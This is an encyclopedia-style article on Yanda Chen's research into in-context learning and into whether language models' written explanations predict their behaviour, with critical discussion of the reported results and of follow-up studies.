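# Yanda Chen's research on model explanations and on filtering hazardous training data

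## Yanda Chen's career and early work on learning from prompts

Yanda Chen is a computer scientist who studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Chen has published research on how these models learn a task from a few examples, whether the explanations they write predict what they will do, and whether removing weapons-related text from their training data makes them safer. Chen wrote nearly all of this research with co-authors.

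Chen studied for a bachelor's degree at Columbia University from 2017 to 2021, began a doctorate in computer science there the same year, and interned at IBM, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Research as a student. Kathleen McKeown and Zhou Yu at Columbia and He He at New York University advised the doctorate. The thesis, *Towards Data-Efficient and Explainable Large Language Models*, is dated 2025 in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Yanda Chen*). Chen is now a member of technical staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Chen's work there includes a 2025 paper on whether reasoning models report what drives their answers, and the filtering experiments that Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* on the company's Alignment Science Blog.

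The earliest paper listed on Yanda Chen's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, dates from 2019, when Chen was an undergraduate. Ruiqi Zhong, Chen and colleagues examined a model that labelled social media posts by gang-involved young people as aggressive or not. The model often based its labels on words like "a" and "on". Experts in the field then marked the words that justified each label, and the team used those marks to check which words the model relied on and to build less biased versions. A model could therefore score well for bad reasons, a concern that returns in Chen's later work on explanations.

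### Pretraining, finetuning and in-context learning

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand labeled film reviews. Both stages change the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output.

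In-context learning uses examples in the prompt, instead of a training run, to show a pretrained model a task, so the model's parameters don't change. Suppose someone wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and types this into the model: "Loved every minute. Positive? Yes. Dull from start to finish. Positive? No. The plot never gets going. Positive?" The model predicts the next token as usual, and if "No" is more probable than "Yes", the review counts as negative.

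It is surprising that this works, since ordinary text contains few lists of labelled examples. It is also unreliable. Zihao Zhao and colleagues observed in 2021 that models are biased towards whichever label appeared most recently in the prompt, so accuracy can depend heavily on the order of the examples. Chen's doctoral work on prompting began with an attempt to remove this sensitivity through training.

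### In-context tuning

During a summer internship at AWS, Chen worked on a direct remedy, which is to finetune the model on the thing it will later have to do. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, started from a large collection of tasks, each with a written instruction and many labelled examples. For a training task $T$, they put together the instruction $I_T$, a handful of examples $S_T$ and one more input $x$ whose correct label $y$ they knew. They then adjusted the parameters $\theta$ to make $y$ more probable as the continuation. Summed over a task's dataset $D_T$ and over all training tasks, the quantity to minimise is

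$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{T} \; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_T} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, S_T, I_T).$$

This is the usual loss for a language model, applied only to the label. The new part is the text before the label, which gives the model practice at using examples, over many tasks and many random choices of examples. Given a new task, the model reads the instruction and examples and answers without updating its parameters. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning to learn.

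The main test used BinaryClfs, a collection of 204 yes-or-no classification tasks, 73 of them for testing. The team excluded training tasks that resembled the test tasks. The score is AUC-ROC, the probability (in percent) that the model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case, so random guessing scores 50. The models were two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

| Method | Examples | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
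| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned model | 0 | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| Untuned model | 5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| Instruction tuning | 0 | 62.9 | 66.3 |
| MAML | 5 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Instruction tuning plus finetuning | 5 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| In-context tuning | 5 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

When both were given five examples, in-context tuning beat the untuned model by 10.6 points on average. Instruction tuning, which trains the model on the same tasks with an instruction but no examples, beat the untuned model with five examples by about 6.5 points, so the examples account for about 4 points of in-context tuning's gain.

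The classical alternative, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), searches for starting parameters from which a few steps of training on a new task's examples will produce a good model. This requires one optimisation nested inside another, which researchers have found unstable, compute-intensive and sensitive to its settings. In-context tuning scored higher than MAML on both models, with 67.4 against 63.3 and 69.8 against 63.9. However, MAML was a weak baseline here, since on the larger model it scored lower with five examples than instruction tuning did with none.

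In-context tuning beat a stronger baseline, instruction tuning followed by a few steps of finetuning on the five new examples, by only 0.4 points on each model. On LAMA, a second benchmark in which the model fills in facts such as the object of a relation, in-context tuning was slightly behind on the smallest model (19.6 against 20.0 with five examples) and ahead on the largest (28.8 against 27.0). Chen and colleagues guessed that the advantage would keep growing with model size, but their largest model had 900 million parameters. Sewon Min and colleagues, who developed much the same method at the same time, found that the finetuning approach did better. They used 16 examples per task instead of at most five, which may have helped finetuning.

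Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer in-context tuning over its best rival. The practical reasons are stronger, because a single frozen model can handle any number of new tasks, and nobody has to choose a learning rate for each task from five labelled examples.

The method also made the model's accuracy vary less with changes to the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in accuracy came from the order of the examples, the choice of examples and the wording of the instruction. On BinaryClfs, the variance from order fell from 9.26 to 1.41 on the medium model and from 8.84 to 1.58 on the large one, about 83% on average. The variance from the choice of examples fell by only 40%, and on LAMA the variance from wording fell by 19%. Training included examples in every order, so the model plausibly learned to ignore order. The choice of examples still mattered a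 good deal, as perhaps it should, since some examples describe a task better than others.

The team also reported that tuning helped most on instructions that had worked badly before, with a correlation of −0.563 between an instruction's original accuracy and its improvement. This figure probably overstates the relationship somewhat, because improvement is measured from the original accuracy, so noise in that accuracy pushes the correlation below zero even without a real effect.

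### Sensitivity as a warning sign

In-context tuning treats sensitivity to the prompt as a defect to remove. The next paper used that sensitivity to identify answers that may be wrong, namely those that change when someone rephrases the question.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, defined sensitivity as the share of prompt changes that flip the predicted label. Let $f(x, I, S, \sigma)$ be the label that the model gives to input $x$ under instruction $I$, with examples $S$ in order $\sigma$, and let $P$ be a set of altered prompts. Then

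$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(I',S',\sigma')\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x,I,S,\sigma)\neq f(x,I',S',\sigma')\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. If three of seven rewordings change the answer, the sensitivity is 3/7, or about 0.43. The team altered prompts in three ways: they swapped in instructions that other people had written for the same task, they garbled or paraphrased the instruction automatically, and they reordered the examples. They ran this on ten classification datasets with two open models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), and four examples in each prompt.

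Label bias, a model's tendency to favour one label whatever the prompt contains, makes uncorrected measurements of sensitivity too low. A model that answers "no" to nearly everything, for example, will rarely change its answer when the question is reworded. To correct for this, the team used prototypical calibration, a method from earlier work. They clustered the model's output probabilities on 1,000 unlabelled inputs, matched each cluster to a label, and gave each new input the label of the cluster it fell into.

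Label bias can hide how often a model changes its answers when an instruction is reworded. On WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, GPT-J changed 1% of its answers under reworded human-written instructions before the correction for label bias and 45% after it. Across the ten datasets, the rate rose from 29% to 43% on GPT-J and from 31% to 50% on GPT-Neo, the smaller model.

The size of the hidden part depends on the correction. With contextual calibration, a simpler method that rescales the probabilities so that an empty input favours no label, the same two rates are 37% and 45%. For automatic edits to the instruction on GPT-J, the raw rate of 12% rises to 33% with one method and only 16% with the other. The adjusted averages are higher with both methods, but there is no single "true" sensitivity. Not every flip is a failure, either, since some edits change the question. One of the team's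 examples replaces a question about whether a product review is positive with one about whether the reviewer would recommend the product, and someone could reasonably answer those differently.

Chen and colleagues then compared sensitivity with accuracy and found that answers that flip easily are more often wrong. The correlation averaged −0.39 on both models for human-written instructions and ranged from −0.28 to −0.40 for the other kinds of change. The relationship is loose, since a correlation of −0.39 accounts for roughly 15% of the variation in correctness. It also varied by dataset, and was near zero (0.04) on WikiQA with GPT-J and human-written instructions.

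SenSel, the method they built on this finding, declines to answer when sensitivity exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, it answers more questions and gets more of them wrong. The team scored methods by their F1 (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms), averaged over all rates of answering. They compared SenSel with MaxProb, which declines when the model's highest label probability is low. With human-written rewordings, SenSel beat MaxProb by 4.1 points on GPT-J and 5.0 on GPT-Neo. With only reordered examples, which need no extra instructions, the margins were 3.0 and 1.4.

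Those are averages, and with contextual calibration the GPT-Neo margin for human-written rewordings shrinks to 0.8. SenSel also runs the model once for every altered prompt, while MaxProb needs only one run. SenSel seems most useful where the model is unstable. It did relatively better on high-sensitivity tasks and MaxProb on low-sensitivity ones, though the correlations were weak (0.28 and −0.17).

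Chen and colleagues suggested that sensitivity is correlated with error because an input whose label flips is an atypical, and therefore harder, example of the concept the prompt is meant to evoke. They stated that their evidence is correlational, so it does not establish that uncertainty causes the flips, and they listed the mechanism as an open question.

### Parallel structures in pretraining text

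Neither of those papers explains where in-context learning comes from. By 2024 other researchers had shown that a model can acquire it from training on sequences of input-output pairs, but real pretraining text does not look like that. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024), Chen, Zhao and colleagues proposed that ordinary prose contains a looser equivalent. A report on infant health may mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and, some sentences later, "infant mortality in 2013". The two phrases follow a similar template, so the first can serve as an example for the second. The team called two phrases in the same stretch of text a parallel structure if they come from the same distribution.

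Two phrases are far too few for an ordinary statistical test of that. The team's solution was to train on one phrase and test on the other. Split each phrase into its last token $x$ and the context $c$ before it. Take a pretrained model with parameters $w$ and train it for a single step on the earlier phrase, $(c_f, x_f)$, which gives slightly different parameters $w_f$. Then see whether the new model is better at predicting the end of the later phrase, $(c_l, x_l)$:

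$$\alpha = \log \frac{p_{w_f}(x_l \mid c_l)}{p_{w}(x_l \mid c_l)}.$$

Here $p_w$ is the model's probability before the training step and $p_{w_f}$ is its probability afterwards. A large $\alpha$ means that training on the first phrase helped the model predict the second, which suggests that the two are examples of the same small "task". Scoring every pair this way would take too much compute, so the team trained on earlier phrases in batches of 128 and limited later phrases to 12 tokens. On a sample of 10,000 stretches of text, the batched scores correlated at 0.71 with scores from training on each phrase separately. The batched scores are accurate enough to find regions rich in parallel structure, though they don't show which earlier phrase helped.

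With the scores in hand, they damaged the text. They took the highest-scoring pairs and replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one, at several rates between 5% and 20%. They then continued the pretraining of four GPT-2 models, from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the damaged text. For comparison, they trained other copies on clean text and on text with the same number of random replacements in random places. Nine simple tasks measured in-context learning, among them changing a verb's tense, telling synonyms from antonyms, and copying a string, with between 64 and 128 examples in the prompt. Here are the average scores for the three larger models, in percentage points above guessing:

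| Model | Clean text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XLarge | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 |

Averaged over all four model sizes, damaging parallel structures reduced in-context accuracy by a relative 51.1%, while damaging random tokens reduced it by 1.5%. The contrast is large on every model, but the relative loss from damaging parallel structures shrinks with size, from 52% on the medium model to 37% and 38% on the two largest. Four models from one family are too few to tell whether the loss levels off or keeps shrinking in larger models.

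A model could also fail these tasks because the damage left it unable to do them at all. To check, the team finetuned the damaged models on 128 examples of each task. Models trained on text without parallel structures then did about as well as those trained on randomly damaged text (49.9 against 50.4 for the smallest model, 62.4 against 62.1 for the largest). They could still learn the tasks, but had lost the ability to work out from a prompt which task to perform.

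One of two older explanations, proposed by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in 2022, tied in-context learning to repetition. They argued that a model trained on repeated phrases develops "induction heads", internal components that find an earlier occurrence of the current phrase and copy what followed it. Chen and colleagues therefore left repetitions intact and damaged only the other parallel structures, and in-context accuracy still fell by 37.9%. Accuracy on the copying task fell by 81.8%, even though the model could still learn from every repeated phrase. This is probably the most striking result in the paper, because it suggests that practice on one kind of pattern helps a model with quite different ones.

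The other explanation was long-range dependency, meaning that distant text helps to predict what comes next. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues had produced in-context learning in 2021 by training models on synthetic documents whose segments shared a hidden source, and Weijia Shi and colleagues had improved it in 2023 by placing related documents side by side during pretraining. When Chen's team damaged tokens that depended on distant text but were not part of a parallel structure, accuracy fell by 17.5%. Distance plays some part, as the phrases in a detected pair were 343 tokens apart on average, but it cannot account for most of the effect.

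The main weakness is how the team removed the parallel structures. They could not afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so every model they used already knew how to learn from a prompt. Putting random tokens at the ends of parallel phrases withholds practice, but it also trains the model to treat earlier patterns as a bad guide to what follows. Chen and colleagues chose this harsher method because merely skipping those tokens would have left the existing ability in place. The experiment therefore shows that corrupting parallel structures can undo in-context learning. It is reasonable to infer that a model trained without these structures would never develop the ability, but the team did not train such a model. The tasks were also easy, since models of this size fail at most hard ones.

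The paper concerns the data and does not establish what happens inside the model when it reads a prompt. Induction heads are one possible explanation, and the team thought models might also use them to predict parallel structures. By 2023, several other groups had argued that a model reading examples internally performs something like gradient descent, with each layer acting as one training step. Most of their evidence came from simple regression problems. Chen and colleagues had used a real gradient step to detect parallel structures, and they suggested testing whether a model reading text with these structures behaves as if it had taken a gradient step.

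## Testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour

Chen's work on prompting was about the answers models give, but in 2023 Chen began studying the explanations they write alongside those answers, and whether a reader can use an explanation to predict what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by asking each model follow-up questions whose answers its own explanation seemed to imply. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2023 and at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, a year later.

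### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, based on its facts and logic. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Simulatability is how well people can use the explanation to predict the model's outputs.

An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, as when a model rejects a job applicant because of her sex but writes that she lacks experience. Chen and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is faithful but doesn't help people predict behaviour. A model's raw parameters are a perfectly faithful account of its behaviour, since running them reproduces every answer, but no person could read them and predict anything. They chose simulatability for this reason. People read explanations to form a mental model, or working idea, of how the system behaves, and an explanation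 that doesn't help with this is of little use to them.

Earlier tests of written explanations usually asked people to predict the answer being explained, which is too easy because the explanation often reveals the answer. Chen's team instead tested predictions on counterfactuals, which are new questions related to the original one. They called the property this measures counterfactual simulatability.

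Their main example is the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered no. The explanation is sensible and factually sound, but it misleads the reader about the model's behaviour.

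### From an explanation to a score

To measure how often this happens, the team had a model answer a question and explain its answer. They then prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write follow-up questions that the explanation should settle, six or ten per explanation depending on the dataset.

Next, people judged what the explanation implied for each follow-up question, which proved difficult. Suppose a model's explanation is that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to whether turtles outlive sharks, since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others disagreed, since the explanation gives no lifespan for either animal.

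The team settled on a stricter rule that let annotators predict an answer only if the explanation entailed one. Annotators had to accept the model's claims, even false ones, and use their own common sense for anything missing. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" entails that the model will say yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" entails nothing about chopsticks, so annotators would mark the question as unpredictable and the team would drop it. The team dropped about 41% of the follow-ups on the main dataset for this reason. They then asked the model the remaining questions and compared its answers with the predictions.

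Let $C^*$ be the set of predictable counterfactuals for an explanation $e_x$. For each counterfactual $x'$, let $h_{e_x}(x')$ be the answer the reader predicts and $o_{x'}$ the answer the model gives. Simulation precision is the share that match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x'\in C^*}\mathbf{1}\left[h_{e_x}(x') = o_{x'}\right].$$

If annotators find four of ten follow-ups unpredictable and the model answers five of the other six as predicted, precision is 5/6, or about 0.83. Predicting yes or no by coin toss would give about 0.5.

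An explanation could score well on precision while covering very little ground. "Muslims do not consume pork" settles fewer questions than "Humans do not consume meat". The second measure, simulation generality, is therefore the diversity of the predictable counterfactuals:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)}\sum_{\substack{x',x''\in C^*\\ x'\neq x''}}\alpha(x',x''),$$

where $\alpha$ is the similarity of two questions. The team computed it in three ways, from shared words, shared sequences of words, and the closeness of numerical representations of the two sentences. Generality turned out to be almost unrelated to precision, with correlations between −0.007 and 0.048, so an explanation that covers more questions is neither more nor less reliable about them.

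### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The main dataset, StrategyQA, consists of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether a pear would sink in water. In the second, Stanford Human Preference (SHP), the model sees a post and two replies and predicts which reply people preferred. Each model explained its answers in two ways, either by writing out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought) or by justifying its answer afterwards (post-hoc explanation).

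The annotators were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had answered at least nine of eleven test questions correctly, and three of them judged each follow-up. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 on StrategyQA and only 0.27 on SHP. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.30), so the team used it as a substitute judge on SHP. They kept human judges for StrategyQA. These are the precision scores in percent:

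| Model and type of explanation | StrategyQA | SHP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, post-hoc | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, post-hoc | 83.9 | 91.5 |

On StrategyQA, a reader who trusted the explanation would mispredict between a sixth and a quarter of the follow-ups, even after the team had removed the unpredictable ones. The SHP scores look better but deserve less weight, because they depend on a judge that had low agreement with people. In half the cases, GPT-4 was also predicting its own answers, so it may have guessed some of them from its own knowledge rather than from the explanation.

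The published version adds a human baseline that the preprint lacked. The team asked annotators to write their own explanations for StrategyQA questions and then answer the follow-ups. Human precision was 91.5%, against 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. Since people also fall short of 100%, the realistic room for improvement is about 9 points rather than 17, but GPT-4's explanations still led to about twice as many wrong predictions as the human ones.

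Chen and colleagues had expected chains of thought to be more precise than post-hoc explanations, since the model writes them before it commits to an answer, but they found no clear difference. Averaged over the two models, post-hoc explanations scored about 1.2 points higher on StrategyQA, and chains of thought scored 1.3 points higher on SHP. (Both versions of the paper reverse these directions in the text, but the scores in the table are clear.) They thought this might mean that the reasoning a model writes down differs from the reasoning it uses, and said that further experiments were needed to settle it.

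To check the method, the team took questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to explain the wrong answer. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. A figure below 50% makes sense, because a forced explanation implies answers that the model wouldn't give. The check shows that the measure can detect very bad explanations, but not that it can separate good ones from slightly better ones.

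### Would training on human approval help?

People also rated how plausible each explanation was. Every question had four explanations (two models, two methods), so the team could check whether the more plausible ones were also more precise. The average correlation between plausibility and precision was +0.012, or +0.021 when computed on ranks. Chen and colleagues inferred that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, may not make explanations more predictive. The reason they gave on their conference poster was that RLHF optimises plausibility.

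This tiny correlation is weaker evidence for the inference than it appears. Each explanation's precision is measured on only about six usable follow-ups. If the true precision were 80%, chance alone would typically move the measured figure by about 16 points, more than twice the largest gap between the four kinds of explanation. Noise of that size pulls any correlation towards zero. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that neither measure was noisy enough to explain the result. In the published version, they say this only of the plausibility ratings, which correlated at 0.388 between annotators.

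The four explanations were probably also fairly similar in quality. If the team had included the forced explanations, which were much less precise and presumably less plausible to people, the correlation might well have been positive. The result still suggests that human ratings are a poor way to choose among several competent explanations. The team didn't train a model in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether RLHF improves precision. Their wording ("may be insufficient") is suitably cautious. They proposed training on the simulatability score directly, and Chen's next paper describes finetuning models to raise precision.

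### Summaries and medical advice

The studies described so far used questions with two possible answers. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, had to redefine a correct prediction. They used GPT-4 Turbo to split each explanation into elements, such as "mention the key event" or "include quotes". A new article counts as predictable if it contains everything the elements refer to. Precision is the share of elements that then appear in the model's summary, so three out of four gives 0.75.

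They applied this to summaries of news articles and to answers to patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website. For medical advice, they split the elements into patient details, which determine whether a new question is predictable, and recommendations, which determine precision. For each task and explanation method, student annotators checked 15 explanations with three counterfactuals each.

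GPT-4 Turbo's precision was lower for medical advice than for summaries. It fell from 0.81 to 0.51 with a chain of thought, and from 0.89 to 0.59 with post-hoc explanations. Generality was also lower for medical advice, at 0.20 and 0.26 respectively, against about 0.5 for summaries. A larger automatic evaluation found the same gap between the two tasks in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3. With a chain of thought, Claude scored 0.93 on summaries but only 0.48 on medical advice.

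Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models' explanations of their own behaviour are better on tasks that need a skill than on tasks that need stored knowledge. Medical answers can also change for good reasons. For example, someone who reports chest pain during exercise should get different advice if they also mention a new high-caffeine supplement, even though the symptom is the same.

However, measurement problems may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 Turbo split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones, and most of its errors were omissions. If GPT-4 Turbo omits a symptom that the explanation relied on, a new patient without that symptom will wrongly count as predictable, and the model being tested will score badly for appropriately giving different advice. The team found that precision rose to 1.00 when the model being tested could see the original explanation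 while answering. This shows that a perfect score is possible, but the check would not catch this kind of error.

The high scores for summaries have a different problem. Almost any competent summary mentions the key event, so a reader could have predicted without an explanation that the model's summary would mention it.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

Chen's original measure, precision, is the accuracy of predictions made with the explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that it doesn't compare these with predictions made without the explanation. If readers would have predicted 75% of GPT-4's answers correctly anyway, a precision of 80% means that the explanation improved their accuracy by only five percentage points.

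They also object that some counterfactuals test something other than the explanation. In one of Chen's examples, a model explains that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea about 1 gram, and the counterfactual question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, you need to know how much it believes a dollar bill weighs. A wrong prediction might therefore be due to the model's odd belief about banknotes rather than a misleading explanation. This is a fair criticism, especially since the example was in the prompt that showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how to write counterfactuals. Chen's team had seen the general problem and told annotators to rely on human knowledge, because finding out what the model believes in every case would take too long.

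Mayne and colleagues have a predictor, which is another language model, guess the answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. In both cases it sees the original question and answer. They divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalised simulatability gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

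If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, or 0.33, which means the explanation removed a third of the errors.

They also replaced the machine-written counterfactuals with real records. Their questions came from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and for most of these a counterfactual was another record that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and averaged over five predictors. A selection of the results, in percent:

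| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Explanations helped for every model, with gains from 11% to 37%. Accuracy with explanations was mostly around 80%, close to Chen's figure for StrategyQA, but here predictors got more than 70% right without any explanation. The tasks differ too much to apply that baseline to Chen's results, though it does show that comparing precision with a coin toss can be misleading.

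An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors get the counterfactual wrong after reading it, which happened in 6% to 15% of cases. In one, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

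Mayne and colleagues tested how much of the gain comes from a model's knowledge of itself by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family of models, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5. They take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. However, about nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's reasoning, so most of it seems to come from a sensible account of the answer, regardless of which model writes it.

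Without explanations, all five predictors too often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't. Explanations reduced this error by between a third and a half. They helped the two strongest predictors by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the weaker ones. Results also varied by subject. On the moral dilemmas, explanations from some models made predictions worse, with a normalised gain of −30% for one version of Gemma 3.

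### Predictions by human readers

Mayne's predictors were all language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) made the same comparison with people. They asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions from StrategyQA, first without its explanations and then with them.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions in 700 and could easily be chance. The normalised gain is about 5%. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, but their figures for human readers are better evidence that explanations make people feel more certain. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call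 police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

Like Chen's study, this one found no clear advantage for chains of thought over post-hoc explanations, but its participants were much less accurate. With follow-ups written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as in Chen's experiment, people who had seen the explanation were right only about half the time. Part of the reason is that the volunteers had to guess even when the explanation didn't point to an answer, whereas Chen's team dropped those questions. Guessing can't explain the whole difference, because people who were right 82% of the time on the predictable 59% of questions and guessed at random on the rest would still score about 69%. Chen's annotators had also passed a test, and Hong and Roth used only 50 starting questions, so the remaining difference could come from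 the readers, the questions or both.

Hong and Roth also ran the comparison with language models as judges and found much larger gains, averaging about 15 points for a stronger judge and 31 for a weaker one. But these judges could decline to guess, and declining counted as an error. With GPT-4's chains of thought and follow-ups written by GPT-4, the stronger judge's overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, mostly because the explanations led it to answer more often. It guessed on 92% of questions instead of 77%, while its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 86% to 88%. On the questions that people had also answered, the language-model judge matched their predictions only about 60% of the time, so gains measured with such judges may not carry over to human readers.

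## Training for consistent explanations, and the 2025 paper on reasoning models

GPT-4's explanations often led readers to expect answers that GPT-4 then didn't give. Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research and elsewhere next tried to reduce this problem by finetuning a smaller model on synthetic examples in which the explanation for one question fits the answers to related ones. The work appeared as a preprint in January 2024 and at COLING, a language processing conference, in 2025.

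### Explanation-consistency finetuning

*Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an inconsistent explanation. A model answers that sparrows can fly and explains that all birds can fly, but it answers no when asked whether penguins can fly. Both answers are correct, but a reader who believed the explanation would have expected the model to answer yes for penguins.

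Their method, EC-finetuning, begins with a question and its explanation. GPT-4 writes related questions that should be answerable from the explanation. Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, then answers each of them with the original question and explanation in its prompt. If the explanation is that comedies are not scary, for example, Claude 2 should answer that the comedy *Superbad* is not scary. The team instructs it to follow the explanation even if the explanation is wrong, and to answer "unknown" if the explanation isn't enough to answer the question. Finally, the team finetunes a third model on the new questions, explanations and answers. They use different models to write the questions and the answers because language models tend to favour their own output.

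The team finetuned Meta's LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters. The training questions came from StrategyQA and two collections of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. The team made two versions of the MedQA data, one with related questions about diagnosis and treatment, like the originals, and one with questions about the underlying medical facts, for a total of four training datasets. They also tested the model on seven datasets that it had not seen in training, all converted to yes-or-no questions. They measured simulation precision, which they renamed consistency, using a language model in place of the human reader.

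Average consistency rose from 66.7 to 73.3 on the four training datasets and from 76.1 to 79.4 on the seven unseen ones. Average accuracy rose too, from 56.1 to 58.8 and from 66.5 to 68.8. These are the unseen datasets, before and after finetuning:

| Dataset | Consistency, related questions | Consistency, rephrased questions | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 72.2 → 75.1 | 73.9 → 72.3 | 56.1 → 62.9 |
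| Natural Questions | 73.1 → 76.1 | 74.0 → 74.2 | 60.8 → 68.8 |
| MS-Marco | 79.0 → 81.7 | 72.2 → 77.6 | 60.0 → 68.7 |
| OBQA | 77.4 → 80.3 | 74.5 → 74.6 | 78.9 → 74.9 |
| MMLU-Medical | 73.7 → 77.4 | 73.9 → 80.0 | 71.4 → 68.7 |
| PubMedQA | 79.5 → 84.0 | 70.2 → 81.9 | 59.3 → 61.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.5 → 80.7 | 77.1 → 79.0 | 79.2 → 76.3 |

The first column is the best evidence for the method, with small gains of 2.7 to 4.5 points on all seven datasets. The rest of the table is less even. On BoolQ, consistency for rephrased questions fell from 73.9 to 72.3, a drop within the margin of error, although Chen and colleagues wrote that consistency improved on every dataset and for both types of question. Consistency barely changed on two other datasets, and PubMedQA alone accounts for about half of the average gain on rephrased questions. Accuracy rose on the four datasets where the model had started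 at about 60% or below, and fell on the three where it had started above 70%.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from consistency itself. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were much stronger than the model they helped train, so their questions and answers may have taught it facts and better habits of explanation. A useful control would finetune the model on the same related questions, with answers that Claude 2 wrote without seeing the original explanation. The team didn't report such a control, but they did report that gains in consistency and accuracy were uncorrelated (0.001), which is some evidence that the method does more than teach the model to answer correctly.

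They also tested the method on StrategyQA using LLaMA-2 for every step, without the stronger models. Consistency rose by a relative 4.4%, compared with about 10% when GPT-4 and Claude 2 wrote the data. Accuracy fell by 5.4% in the LLaMA-2 test.

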